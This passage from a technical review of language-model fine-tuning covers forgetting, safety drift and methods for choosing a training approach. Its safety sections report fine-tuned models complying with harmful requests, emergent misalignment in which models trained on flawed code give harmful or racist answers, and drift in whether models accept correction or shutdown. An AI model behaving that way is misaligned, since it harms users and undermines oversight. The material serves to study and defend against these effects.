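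The kind of training data strongly affected how often models complied with harmful requests. Seven of the models went through three LoRA runs on each dataset. Compliance rose by at least 10 percentage points in all 21 runs on Alpaca, 18 of 21 on Dolly and 15 of 21 on a set of coding instructions. School mathematics raised it that much in only one model, OLMo-2-13B, and medical exam questions in none. A likely reason is that instruction datasets show the model complying immediately with open-ended requests, which are similar in form to harmful ones. Training all the weights did more damage than LoRA. Llama-3.1-8B complied with 0.7% of harmful requests before training on the instruction datasets, 34% to 59% after LoRA and 54% to 84% after full fine-tuning.

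Training on a narrow task dataset can still make a model less safe. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports a substantial loss of safety in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct after LoRA training on the same school mathematics problems. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct kept its refusals in Cao and colleagues' runs, but those runs were short, so they don't show what longer training on a task dataset would do. Compliance also differed by up to 26 points between runs that used the same model and data but different random seeds.

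Cao and colleagues also tested whether the fine-tuned models could still distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. They trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads one of the model's internal vectors, on each original model and applied it unchanged to the fine-tuned versions. At the last token of the user's request, the probes separated harmful from harmless requests almost perfectly in all 138 versions, including one that complied with 91.7% of the harmful requests.

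The change appeared a few tokens later, at the end of the fixed text that comes before the model's answer, where the model computes the answer's first token. In versions with weakened refusals, the probe's separation there had shrunk to a median of 38% of its original size, compared with 87% in the others. The separation became smaller as compliance rose.

The models had therefore kept the distinction but stopped acting on it, although a probe shows only what information is present, not what the model uses. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) similarly proposes that fine-tuning on harmless data disrupts the mechanism near the output that produces refusals. This would also explain why refusals can be recovered. Someone with only task data could try a small replay set of harmful requests from public benchmarks, with the base model's refusals as answers.

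### Drift across 15 behaviours

Elcock, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment*, a study from July 2026, measured 15 behaviours in six groups:

- safety: refusing harmful requests, and resisting prompts designed to get round refusals
- factuality: truthfulness and made-up information
- stability of opinions: consistency, and agreeing with whatever the user thinks
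- social harm: toxic language and stereotypes
- controllability: accepting correction or shutdown, self-awareness, and preferences for power, survival, short-term reward and cooperation with other AI systems
- instruction following

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on mathematics and on programming changed the behaviour scores of four instruction-tuned models, with 1.7 to 8 billion weights, by an average of 5.0 points in either direction. Single changes ranged from −26 to +18. Scores rose in 28 of the 60 combinations of model and behaviour and fell in 30, so averaging the gains and losses together would have hidden most of the change. Reinforcement learning on the same tasks changed the scores by 1.5 points on average.

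During mathematics training, Qwen2.5-3B's IFEval score had fallen 7.4 points by the first checkpoint and 11.8 points by the end, so stopping early would not have prevented all of the loss.

Elcock and colleagues then added a KL penalty on the task text to SFT. The table covers 112 more detailed scores from two models with three billion weights. A score counts as changed or unchanged only when the statistics clearly place it outside or inside a margin of 5 points:

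| Strength of the KL penalty | Changed | Unchanged | Unclear | Average change (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 (plain SFT) | 32 | 33 | 47 | 4.68 |
| 0.05 | 33 | 30 | 49 | 4.26 |
| 0.1 | 27 | 35 | 50 | 3.80 |
| 0.5 | 13 | 46 | 53 | 2.29 |

The weak penalties had little effect, as with general abilities, and the strongest halved the drift. The penalty pulls the model back whichever way it has moved, so it also undid some improvements. Each setting was run only once, and SFT used learning rates of 1e-5 and 2e-5, which are high enough to cause much of the drift by themselves.

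Elcock and colleagues measured a weaker internal separation between refusing and complying after SFT. They measured it at the last token before the answer, where Cao and colleagues found the change, so their results don't show that the models had stopped recognising harmful requests.

### Harm that the data teaches

In all these cases the training data showed neither the lost behaviour nor its opposite. A different problem arises when the recorded answers themselves are harmful. *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2025) describes the best-known example, in which Jan Betley and colleagues (2025) trained models to answer ordinary coding requests with code that contained hidden security flaws. The models then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code, such as suggesting self-harm or expressing racist and sexist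 views. This effect, known as emergent misalignment, was strongest in large models such as GPT-4o, but later researchers produced it in models with only half a billion weights.

Methods for preventing forgetting may not fix this. Someone who trains on harmless product questions can preserve the model's other behaviour without making the task harder to learn. But with the flawed code, the unwanted behaviour is part of what lowers the task loss, so a method that helps the model learn the task well may also help it learn the harmful behaviour.

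The two kinds of damage overlap. Harmless data can also cause emergent misalignment, though to a much smaller extent, which suggests that forgotten safety training is part of the explanation. Another explanation is that making a model harmful in general takes a smaller change to its weights than making it harmful in only one field.

Kaczér and colleagues tested several defences on four harmful datasets and on harmless tasks. Three of them need no general data:

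- The KL penalty suppressed broad misalignment, but the model learned poorly on an arithmetic task whose answers differ a lot from what it would normally give.
- Inoculation prompting puts an instruction to be evil in the system prompt during training. It worked well with 32 billion weights and less well with seven billion.
- Preventive steering adds an internal vector associated with evil answers during training, so that the weights shift away from it to compensate. It prevented misalignment in supervised training, but could stop the model from learning at all in reinforcement learning.

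Mixing in random general instructions did not hinder learning, but it reduced misalignment only moderately and made answers less coherent. The best results came from selecting the general examples that a deliberately misaligned model predicts much worse than the original model does. If ℓ is an example's average loss per token, the score is

$$s=\frac{\ell_{\text{misaligned}}-\ell_{\text{original}}}{\ell_{\text{original}}+\varepsilon}$$

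where ε is a small constant that stops very low losses from dominating. This needs general data and several misaligned models. Many of the top-scoring examples were refusals, and these made the model's answers to general questions less coherent, so Kaczér and colleagues filtered them out. For the same reason, it is best to start with only a few refusals in a replay set and to check ordinary answers as well.

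The most direct protection is to read a sample of the task data and check whether its answers would be acceptable from the finished model in every context.

### A KL penalty that fades out

Reading the task data does not reveal every trait a model might learn from it. In subliminal learning, which Alex Cloud and colleagues discovered, a model picks up traits from text that another model wrote, even when the text seems unrelated to those traits. For example, a teacher model instructed to love owls can pass on that preference through lists of numbers. The effect has occurred reliably only between models built on the same base, so it matters most when the task data comes from a model that shares a base with the one being trained.

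In September 2026, Yanagisawa, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models*, tested a KL penalty that acts mainly at the start of training. If t runs from 0 to 1 over E epochs, its strength is

$$\lambda(t)=\begin{cases}\lambda_0 & t\le 1/E\\[2pt] \lambda_0\,\dfrac{1-t}{1-1/E} & t>1/E\end{cases}$$

With λ₀ = 1 and three epochs, the strength is 1 throughout the first epoch, 0.5 at the end of the second and 0 at the end of the third.

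In one experiment, a teacher solved school mathematics problems in French, and Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct trained on the solutions. Yanagisawa and colleagues then asked it questions in English. The table gives the share of answers in French, averaged over the whole of training, and the final score on mathematics (GSM8K):

| When the penalty applied | Answers in French (%) | GSM8K (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
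| Before training | 5.5 | 29.3 |
| Never | 74.6 | 59.1 |
| First epoch, then fading out | 5.5 | 51.8 |
| First epoch only | 7.3 | 56.4 |
| Throughout, at constant strength | 4.3 | 38.2 |
| Last epoch only | 39.1 | 42.0 |

Applying the penalty only in the first epoch kept the model answering in English through the next two, with a loss of less than 3 points in mathematics. The figure for applying it only in the last epoch is less informative, because the average includes two epochs without the penalty. The result fits the earlier finding that proximal SFT could not repair the damage from a short preceding phase of ordinary SFT.

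In a second set of experiments, the teacher models favoured particular animals. Across five models, the fading penalty cut the average rise in the probability of naming the teacher's favourite animal from 3.3 to 0.85 points. The average gain in mathematics fell only slightly, from 23.0 to 22.2 points, although Llama-3-8B gained 7.3 points less with the penalty.

None of this shows that a fading penalty prevents harmful behaviour. Yanagisawa and colleagues could not reliably pass on misalignment in the same way, so they could not test the penalty against it. Kaczér and colleagues also cite evidence that broad misalignment returns after very little training without a KL penalty, and a fading penalty leaves the end of training without one. A constant penalty is the more cautious choice for data that may contain harmful answers.

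### Truthfulness and calibration

Prashant and colleagues measured three kinds of reliability in Qwen3-4B. TruthfulQA tests whether a model prefers true answers to common misconceptions. HaluEval gives it a correct answer and an invented one and asks which is invented. For calibration, they asked the model for a confidence between 0 and 100 with each TruthfulQA answer and calculated the Brier score, the average of

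$$(\text{confidence}-\text{correct})^2$$

with confidence as a fraction and "correct" equal to 1 or 0. A wrong answer given with 90% confidence scores 0.81 and a right one scores 0.01, so lower is better. These are the changes after training on the invented authors, in points, with the Brier score multiplied by 100:

| Method | Task accuracy (%) | TruthfulQA | HaluEval | Brier score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
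| SFT | 83.5 | −13.9 | −9.8 | +14.7 |
| L2 penalty | 83.5 | −12.0 | −1.2 | +13.6 |
| LoRA | 82.3 | −16.4 | −4.3 | +14.9 |
| Averaging with the base weights | 82.5 | −19.9 | −7.8 | +17.5 |
| TALR | 62.5 | −5.4 | +5.1 | +12.7 |
| Selective token masking | 53.8 | −0.7 | +3.7 | +1.9 |
| FINCH | 83.3 | −2.6 | +3.3 | +9.1 |

FINCH was the only method that both learned the facts and stayed close to the base model on TruthfulQA. Selective token masking did the least damage because it learned almost nothing, barely improving on the 53.5% accuracy from before training.

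Calibration is harder to protect. Part of any rise in the Brier score comes from more wrong answers rather than worse confidence estimates. If the model always stated 90% confidence, each point of accuracy it lost would add 0.8 points to the score. That would account for about 11 of the 14.7 points added under SFT, but only about 2 of the 9.1 added under FINCH. Most of the rise under FINCH therefore probably came from worse confidence estimates.

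With fine-tuning on chemistry questions, FINCH slightly improved the TruthfulQA score, while SFT lowered it by 5.9 points. However, the Brier score, where higher is worse, rose more with FINCH (2.6) than with SFT (1.4). Developers whose users rely on the model's stated confidence need to test that confidence whichever method they use.

### How new facts displace old ones

In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (April 2026), Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues tracked individual facts through training. They asked Qwen2.5-1.5B each question many times, with different worked examples in the prompt, to find the facts it always got right and those it never did. They then trained it on 8,000 facts of each kind and tested it on other facts it had always got right. Accuracy on these rose to 93% while the model learned the question format, then fell by about 15 percentage points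 as it learned the new facts. When the training data contained only known facts, accuracy stayed at about 96%.

To find out why, they invented towns and taught the model which country each was in. Some names recombined pieces of real ones, such as Bergadena, from Bergamo and Pasadena. Others were random identifiers such as Loc_fcfb46ee. When the model was taught a million new facts, the name-like towns lowered its score on real places by 39 points, and the identifiers lowered it by at most 4. The model learned all the new facts both times, so a lack of room for them can't explain the difference.

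The damage also rose in steps with similarity. Kaplan and colleagues made two intermediate kinds of name and measured how close each kind was to real cities in the base model's internal vectors, before any training. These are the results for 10,000 new facts:

| Kind of name | Similarity to real cities | Loss on known facts (points) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random identifier | 0.45 | 2.1 |
| Mostly random | 0.58 | 3.8 |
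| Partly random | 0.64 | 7.2 |
| Name-like | 0.71 | 10.3 |

They explain this with a simple model of memory. Let k be the internal vector for a place and u the output vector for a country. After one training step on a new place j, whose country is a, the score of any country y for a known place h changes by

$$\eta\;\,u_y\cdot(u_a-\bar u)\;\times\;(k_j\cdot k_h)$$

where η is the learning rate and ū is the average output vector under the model's current prediction. The first part pushes the score towards the new answer, and the second sets how much of that push reaches the known place. Learning that Bergadena is in Greece therefore moves Milan towards Greece too, because their internal vectors are similar. The formula is a simplification, but the experiments support it better than the flip counts support the merging theory of forgetting, because Kaplan and colleagues varied the overlap directly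 and forgetting followed.

The best remedy was what they call self-distillation. Unlike on-policy self-distillation, it doesn't generate any text. It is a KL penalty on the recorded answers, with λ = 1, towards a copy of the model frozen after one epoch on known facts. They compared it with several restrictions on the weights:

| Method | Known facts still correct (%) | New facts learned (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
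| SFT | 78.0 | 94.6 |
| L2 penalty towards the frozen copy | 80.9 | 94.9 |
| EWC | 82.6 | 94.8 |
| LoRA, rank 64 | 83.4 | 94.8 |
| KL penalty towards the frozen copy | 90.8 | 93.4 |
| Training only the attention layers | 93.1 | 1.0 |

A stronger EWC penalty raised the share of known facts the model kept to 86.9%, but the model learned only 44.4% of the new ones. Similarly, the L2 penalty reduced forgetting with the invented towns only when it was strong enough to hinder learning. Both penalties limit how far weights move regardless of which answers change, whereas the KL penalty acts on the answers directly. Training only the attention layers suits tasks where the model should learn a format but no new facts.

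The KL penalty did much better here than on translation. The penalty was stronger, and the training questions were similar in kind to the test questions. On 15,000 varied Alpaca instructions, the benefit was smaller but still visible. Accuracy on known facts was 82.0% before training, 79.5% after SFT and 85.2% after training with the KL penalty, on a test of only 229 questions.

Models are more likely to lose facts they know less securely. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B lost 11 to 12 points on facts they had always got right, but 18 to 19 on facts they had got right only sometimes. The invented authors also have ordinary-looking names, so overlap may be part of why SFT on them lowered TruthfulQA scores so much. Data about part numbers or account codes is probably less risky than data about people and places.

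### Checks before release

Each of these tests should compare the base model with the exact weights that users will get, since another run with the same settings can behave differently:

1. Send a few hundred harmful requests in the chat format users will see, and count how many the model fulfils. Include some that try to talk it out of refusing.
2. Send harmless requests that sound risky or leave something out, because fine-tuning can also make a model refuse too often.
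3. Ask open questions about everyday matters unrelated to the task and read the answers for harmful advice, especially if another model wrote the training data.
4. Run TruthfulQA and ask for a confidence with each answer, then compare both accuracy and the Brier score.
5. Before training, collect questions about real people, places or products similar to those in the task data. Keep the ones the base model answers correctly every time and those it answers correctly only sometimes, and ask them all again afterwards.

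## Choosing a method for the data at hand

Few experiments compare the main methods on the same task, and the two widest comparisons reached different conclusions about which method is best. Prashant and colleagues taught models facts about invented authors, and Lin and colleagues trained models to calculate clinical scores. Most of the difference in their conclusions seems to come from the tasks and from how the researchers chose their settings, so it is useful for choosing a method for a new dataset.

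### New facts

These are the results for Qwen3-4B on the invented authors, sorted by task accuracy. The general change is the average change in score, in points, on two tests of common sense (HellaSwag and WinoGrande), IFEval and MMLU. The last column gives the largest fall on any one of these tests.

| Method | Task accuracy (%) | General change | Largest fall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SFT | 83.5 | −9.6 | −19.6 |
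| L2 penalty | 83.5 | −5.4 | −14.3 |
| FINCH | 83.3 | +0.1 | −0.8 |
| Weight averaging | 82.5 | −15.7 | −37.8 |
| LoRA | 82.3 | −7.4 | −9.2 |
| FLOW | 77.5 | −8.0 | −13.7 |
| SFT, low rate | 65.8 | −1.5 | −3.8 |
| TALR | 62.5 | −2.5 | −5.2 |
| DFT | 55.8 | −1.1 | −2.7 |
| Token masking | 53.8 | +0.6 | −1.2 |
| Before training | 53.5 | 0 | 0 |

FINCH is the only method that taught the model the facts without a large loss elsewhere. Models trained with methods that reduce the weight of individual hard tokens forgot little, but mostly because they learned little. Prashant and colleagues set the masking threshold at a perplexity of 2.5, which drops every token with a probability below 0.4, including nearly any invented name. With higher thresholds, the model learned more but forgot roughly as much as with SFT.

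Results were similar on Llama-3-8B, where FINCH reached 84.3% with an average loss of 1.2 points and low-rate SFT reached 69.5% with a loss of 1.4.

### Clinical calculations

On MedCalc the simplest method came out ahead. The table shows percentages averaged over Qwen2.5-3B, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B, all trained at a learning rate of 1e-6:

| Method | Task | General |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SFT | 53.4 | 69.2 |
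| L2 penalty | 50.6 | 69.7 |
| TALR | 50.1 | 71.7 |
| FLOW | 46.9 | 69.2 |
| Weight averaging | 19.8 | 72.7 |
| LoRA | 18.1 | 49.0 |

LoRA did very badly here, but it was almost certainly undertrained. Its task score rose to 26.6% at a learning rate of 5e-6 and was probably still climbing. O'Neill and colleagues found that LoRA worked best at around 1e-3, a thousand times the rate in the table. Han and colleagues found the same best rate when they trained Qwen2.5-0.5B on Korean text. The model learned nearly twice as much at 1e-3 as at 1e-4, and the best rate for LoRA was ten times that for full fine-tuning.

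LoRA's low general score comes from Gemma, which scored 12.41% at both learning rates even though its task score rose from 22.3% to 38.6%. The identical results suggest a fault in the test or in the runs. Undertraining doesn't explain the low score, since an adapter that has hardly trained should leave the model much as it was. On the two Qwen models, LoRA's general average was 67.4%, compared with 70.2% for SFT. At a learning rate of 5e-6, it was 66.2%, compared with 43.8% for SFT. The LoRA row is therefore best ignored.

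Prashant and colleagues gave LoRA its own learning rates, from 2e-4 upwards, and it learned about as much as SFT and forgot about a quarter less. Results elsewhere are mixed. *Are Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning Methods Really Different?* (2026) compares six methods that train only a small number of weights, and LoRA forgot least in nine of 12 settings. But in *Teaching LLMs Brazilian Healthcare* (2026), which fine-tuned Qwen2.5 on clinical guidelines, LoRA learned less and forgot more than full fine-tuning, and its IFEval score fell by 11 and 14 points at the two training set sizes.

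LoRA normally leaves the output embeddings frozen. When Han and colleagues trained them at the adapter's high learning rate, loss on general text rose far more than with frozen embeddings, by 23 times as much on Qwen2.5-0.5B and 16 times as much on TinyLlama.

### Why the rankings differ

The two tasks are unfamiliar to the models in different ways. On MedCalc, the models already gave most training tokens a probability close to 1, so low-rate SFT had 20 epochs to learn only a few hard tokens. The data about invented authors consists largely of names and dates that no model could predict, and training on it lasted at most five epochs.

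The rare hard tokens were essential even on MedCalc. When Lin and colleagues fixed TALR's temperature at 1, which makes it nearly the same as DFT, Qwen3-4B never scored above 21.7%, compared with 58.3% when the temperature varied with the loss.

The two groups also selected their runs differently. Lin and colleagues used the same learning rate for every method and kept the checkpoint with the best task score. Prashant and colleagues tried six learning rates for most methods, from 5e-6 to 1e-4, and kept whichever scored best on held-out task questions. They set a limit on forgetting only for low-rate SFT. The other baselines might also have had settings that lost less than 2 points, but the group did not look for them.

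This probably explains why weight averaging failed in opposite ways. Choosing the learning rate only for a high task score after averaging favours a rate so high that half of the weight change is still enough to learn the facts, but scores on the general tests fall. At a fixed low rate, half of the change was too small to learn the calculations.

Penalty strengths are also hard to compare between papers. Prashant and colleagues used an L2 strength of 0.001 throughout. It nearly halved the forgetting on the facts, but when they trained Qwen3-4B on Galician, the model lost 18.6 points with the penalty and 14.3 with plain SFT. On OLMo-2-1B, Han and colleagues' L2 penalty removed 6% of the forgetting at a strength of 1 and 42% at a strength of 10. Their KL penalty, at a strength of 0.1, reduced what the same model learned by 95%, whereas the KL penalty that Li and colleagues used on their agents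 let Qwen3.5-4B learn the target task almost as well as it did with plain SFT. A strength copied from a paper therefore needs checking for its effect on the task loss.

Finally, in each of these comparisons, the method that comes out best is one the researchers introduced themselves. Prashant and colleagues favour FINCH, Li and colleagues PG-SFT, and Han and colleagues their change to the optimiser. Lin and colleagues list both low-rate SFT and TALR as their own contributions. Researchers know how to tune their own method and tend to choose tasks that motivate it, so a method's results in other researchers' experiments are often more informative. TALR did well for Lin and colleagues but has done worse for most others who tried it. None of the other comparisons here includes FINCH.

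### A loss budget

A ranking by task score and a ranking by retention give different winners, and adding the two scores together lets a large gain hide serious damage. It is simpler to fix in advance how much general ability one is willing to lose, drop every run that loses more, and take the best task score among those left:

$$m^*=\arg\max_m\,T_m\quad\text{subject to}\quad \bar G_0-\bar G_m\le B$$

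Here T is the task score of run m, Ḡ is its average on the general tests, Ḡ₀ is the base model's average and B is the budget. With a budget of 2 points, FINCH, low-rate SFT, DFT and token masking qualify in the table on invented authors, and FINCH has by far the best task score. Here is the same rule applied to all six of Prashant and colleagues' settings. The Galician score is the rate of wins and ties against the base model, as decided by a judge that rated only the quality of the language, not whether the answers were correct.

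| Model and task | Best within budget | Task score | Second best | Task score | Plain SFT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-4B, authors | FINCH | 83.3 | Low-rate SFT | 65.8 | 83.5 |
| Qwen3-4B, chemistry | FINCH | 65.0 | Low-rate SFT | 56.7 | 62.5 |
| Qwen3-4B, Galician | Token masking | 81.5 | DFT | 80.0 | 89.0 |
| Llama-3-8B, authors | FINCH | 84.3 | Low-rate SFT | 69.5 | 83.3 |
| Llama-3-8B, chemistry | FINCH | 56.7 | Token masking | 55.0 | 55.8 |
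| Llama-3-8B, Galician | FINCH | 98.5 | Low-rate SFT | 94.0 | 97.0 |

The rule rejects FINCH only once, and narrowly. On Galician, Qwen3-4B scored 90.0 with FINCH but lost an average of 2.4 points on the general tests, 0.4 over the limit, so the rule picks a method that scores 8.5 points lower on the task. The limit should be looser in a case like this, because 0.4 points is well within the sampling error of most test panels. A second limit on the largest drop on any one test, perhaps 5 points, would catch damage that the average hides. FINCH would narrowly fail that limit too, because it lost 5.1 points on MMLU in the same run.

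MedCalc is harder to judge because the table has no general score for the untrained models. The averaged model learned little, so its general score of 72.7% is a rough stand-in. Against that baseline, SFT, at 69.2%, exceeds a budget of 2 points, and TALR is the method to choose. But nearly all of SFT's loss comes from Gemma3-4B, which lost 9 points measured in the same way. Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen3-4B each lost less than a point with SFT and had their best task scores with it. With Gemma, none of the methods that learned the task stayed within 2 points. The budget has to be applied to the model one intends to use, since a method chosen from an average over models can suit none of them.

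For both of the agent models that Li and colleagues trained, the rule picks PG-SFT.

The best of many runs looks better than it is, so it helps to split the questions that test general abilities in half, using one half to choose a run and the other to check its score.

### Four questions

The four questions below narrow the list of methods to try. They are in this order because answering an early one can make the later ones unnecessary.

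If the software knows which requests belong to the task, the simplest choice is a LoRA adapter that is active only for those requests. If requests arrive mixed together, an accurate router can send each one to the fine-tuned or the original model, provided there is memory for both. Otherwise, one set of weights has to handle both the task and general requests.

**Are the hard tokens content or style?** Reading the few hundred training tokens that the base model finds hardest usually settles this.

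- If they are mostly names, numbers, codes or words of a new language, they are what the model has to learn. FINCH and low-rate SFT are the first methods to try, and DFT and token masking are poor choices.
- If they are mostly unusual phrasing, it makes sense to have the base model rewrite the answers, or to try EAFT or TALR.
- If many of the answers are wrong or careless, none of these methods will help much. Ren and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B-Base on mathematics solutions of low quality, and its score on MATH-500 fell from 77.8% to 74.8%. It rose to 95.1% with long solutions that a script had checked.

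Another problem with data in a new language or in code is that it leaves out most of the vocabulary. Before training, Han and colleagues measure this as the share of tokens in general text that appear fewer than 1,000 times in the new data. With the 410-million-weight version of Pythia, an older research model, the share was 34% for mathematics, 56% for code and 63% for Korean. Forgetting followed the same order, with loss on general text rising by 0.04, 0.08 and 0.66. The share can be used to rank datasets only for the same base model, and the threshold of 1,000 suits training sets of tens of millions of tokens. With a few thousand examples, almost every token would fall below it.

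Where the share is high, their change to the optimiser is worth adding. Adam divides each weight's update by the recent size of its gradient plus a tiny constant, normally 1e-8. Raising this constant to 1e-4 for the output embeddings alone nearly stops updates to those that receive only very small gradients. When Qwen2.5-0.5B was trained on Korean text, this removed 68% of the forgetting and the model learned slightly more. An L2 penalty removed 64% but reduced learning by 15%, and a low learning rate reduced learning by 54%. With general English instructions as training data, the optimiser change removed only about 5% to 15% of the forgetting.

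**Can the model be sampled during training?** Sampling is usually possible when the data consists of single questions and answers. On-policy self-distillation is then an option if the model has at least about seven billion weights and the reference in the teacher's prompt explains the answer rather than just stating it. It is a poor choice for short isolated facts. Sampling is usually impractical for agents whose actions need a live environment, so the remaining options are PG-SFT or a KL penalty strong enough to have an effect.

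Replay can be used in both cases, because the base model can write the general text before training begins. How much it helps depends on the text. In the Brazilian experiment, mixing in an equal amount of public English web text reduced the average loss only from 1.9 to 1.4 points on the smaller training set, helped less on the larger one, and lowered the task scores.

Short runs with replay at several strengths give a rough idea of whether the model has spare capacity. If it learns more only when it also forgets more, it may be nearly full. In that case, moving to a larger base model may help more than further tuning, since Marek and colleagues saw less forgetting in larger models. Keeping the new facts out of the weights may also help more than further tuning.

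### An invented example

The company and numbers in this example are invented. A firm that repairs laboratory pumps has 2,400 questions from technicians, with answers from its help desk. It wants an instruction-tuned model with eight billion weights to answer such questions on laptops without an internet connection. It holds back 200 of the questions for testing and allows an average loss of up to 2 points across general tests, with a loss of at most 5 on any one.

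The firm first tests the base model without further training. The model answers 58 of the 200 questions, or 142 when a search program adds the closest page of the repair manual to the prompt. Any fine-tuned model therefore has to answer more than 142.

Technicians use the same chat window for repairs, emails and translations, and their laptops have room for only one model, so that model must handle all three.

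The firm then reads the 300 hardest tokens in the training answers. Of these, 210 are fault codes, part numbers and torque settings. Most of the others are ticket numbers that the help desk puts at the start of each answer. The technicians don't need the ticket numbers, so the firm deletes them. The remaining hard tokens are content, so the firm rules out the methods that give hard tokens less weight, which leaves FINCH and low-rate SFT.

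The firm can sample from the model, but it does so only for replay. It skips on-policy self-distillation because the answers are short facts. The replay set contains 240 texts that the base model writes from the start token alone, and its answers to 300 everyday requests, including emails, translations and a few harmful requests that it refuses. With replay, the task loss still falls to the level of plain SFT, so the model seems to have room for the new facts. Combining FINCH with replay is a guess, since none of the comparisons above tested them together.

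| Invented run | Task (of 200) | General change | Largest fall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Base model, plain prompt | 58 | 0 | 0 |
| Base model with manual page | 142 | 0 | 0 |
| SFT at 2e-5 | 164 | −8.7 | −19.5 |
| SFT at 2e-6 | 118 | −1.3 | −3.1 |
| FINCH | 160 | −2.6 | −6.4 |
| FINCH with replay | 157 | −0.9 | −2.8 |

The budget rules out SFT at the higher rate and FINCH alone. Of the remaining fine-tuned models, FINCH with replay has the best task score. It correctly answers 31 questions that the base model with the manual gets wrong, and misses 16 that that model gets right. The net gain of 15 is a little over twice its standard error of 6.9, so it is probably real. If the gain had been only five or six questions, the firm should have used the base model with the manual, which doesn't reduce general ability.

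The firm stops anyway, because it changes its part numbers every few months. The fine-tuned model would keep giving the old numbers until somebody retrained and retested it, whereas replacing a page of the manual takes a minute. The firm works instead on improving the search program, which had found the wrong page for most of the 58 questions that the base model missed.

Fine-tuning would make sense again if the search found the right page but the model still answered poorly, for example by skipping a safety step or ignoring the required format. The firm could then train with the manual page in each prompt. The model could copy codes and part numbers from the page, so fewer tokens would be hard to predict, and training would mostly teach it how to use the page.
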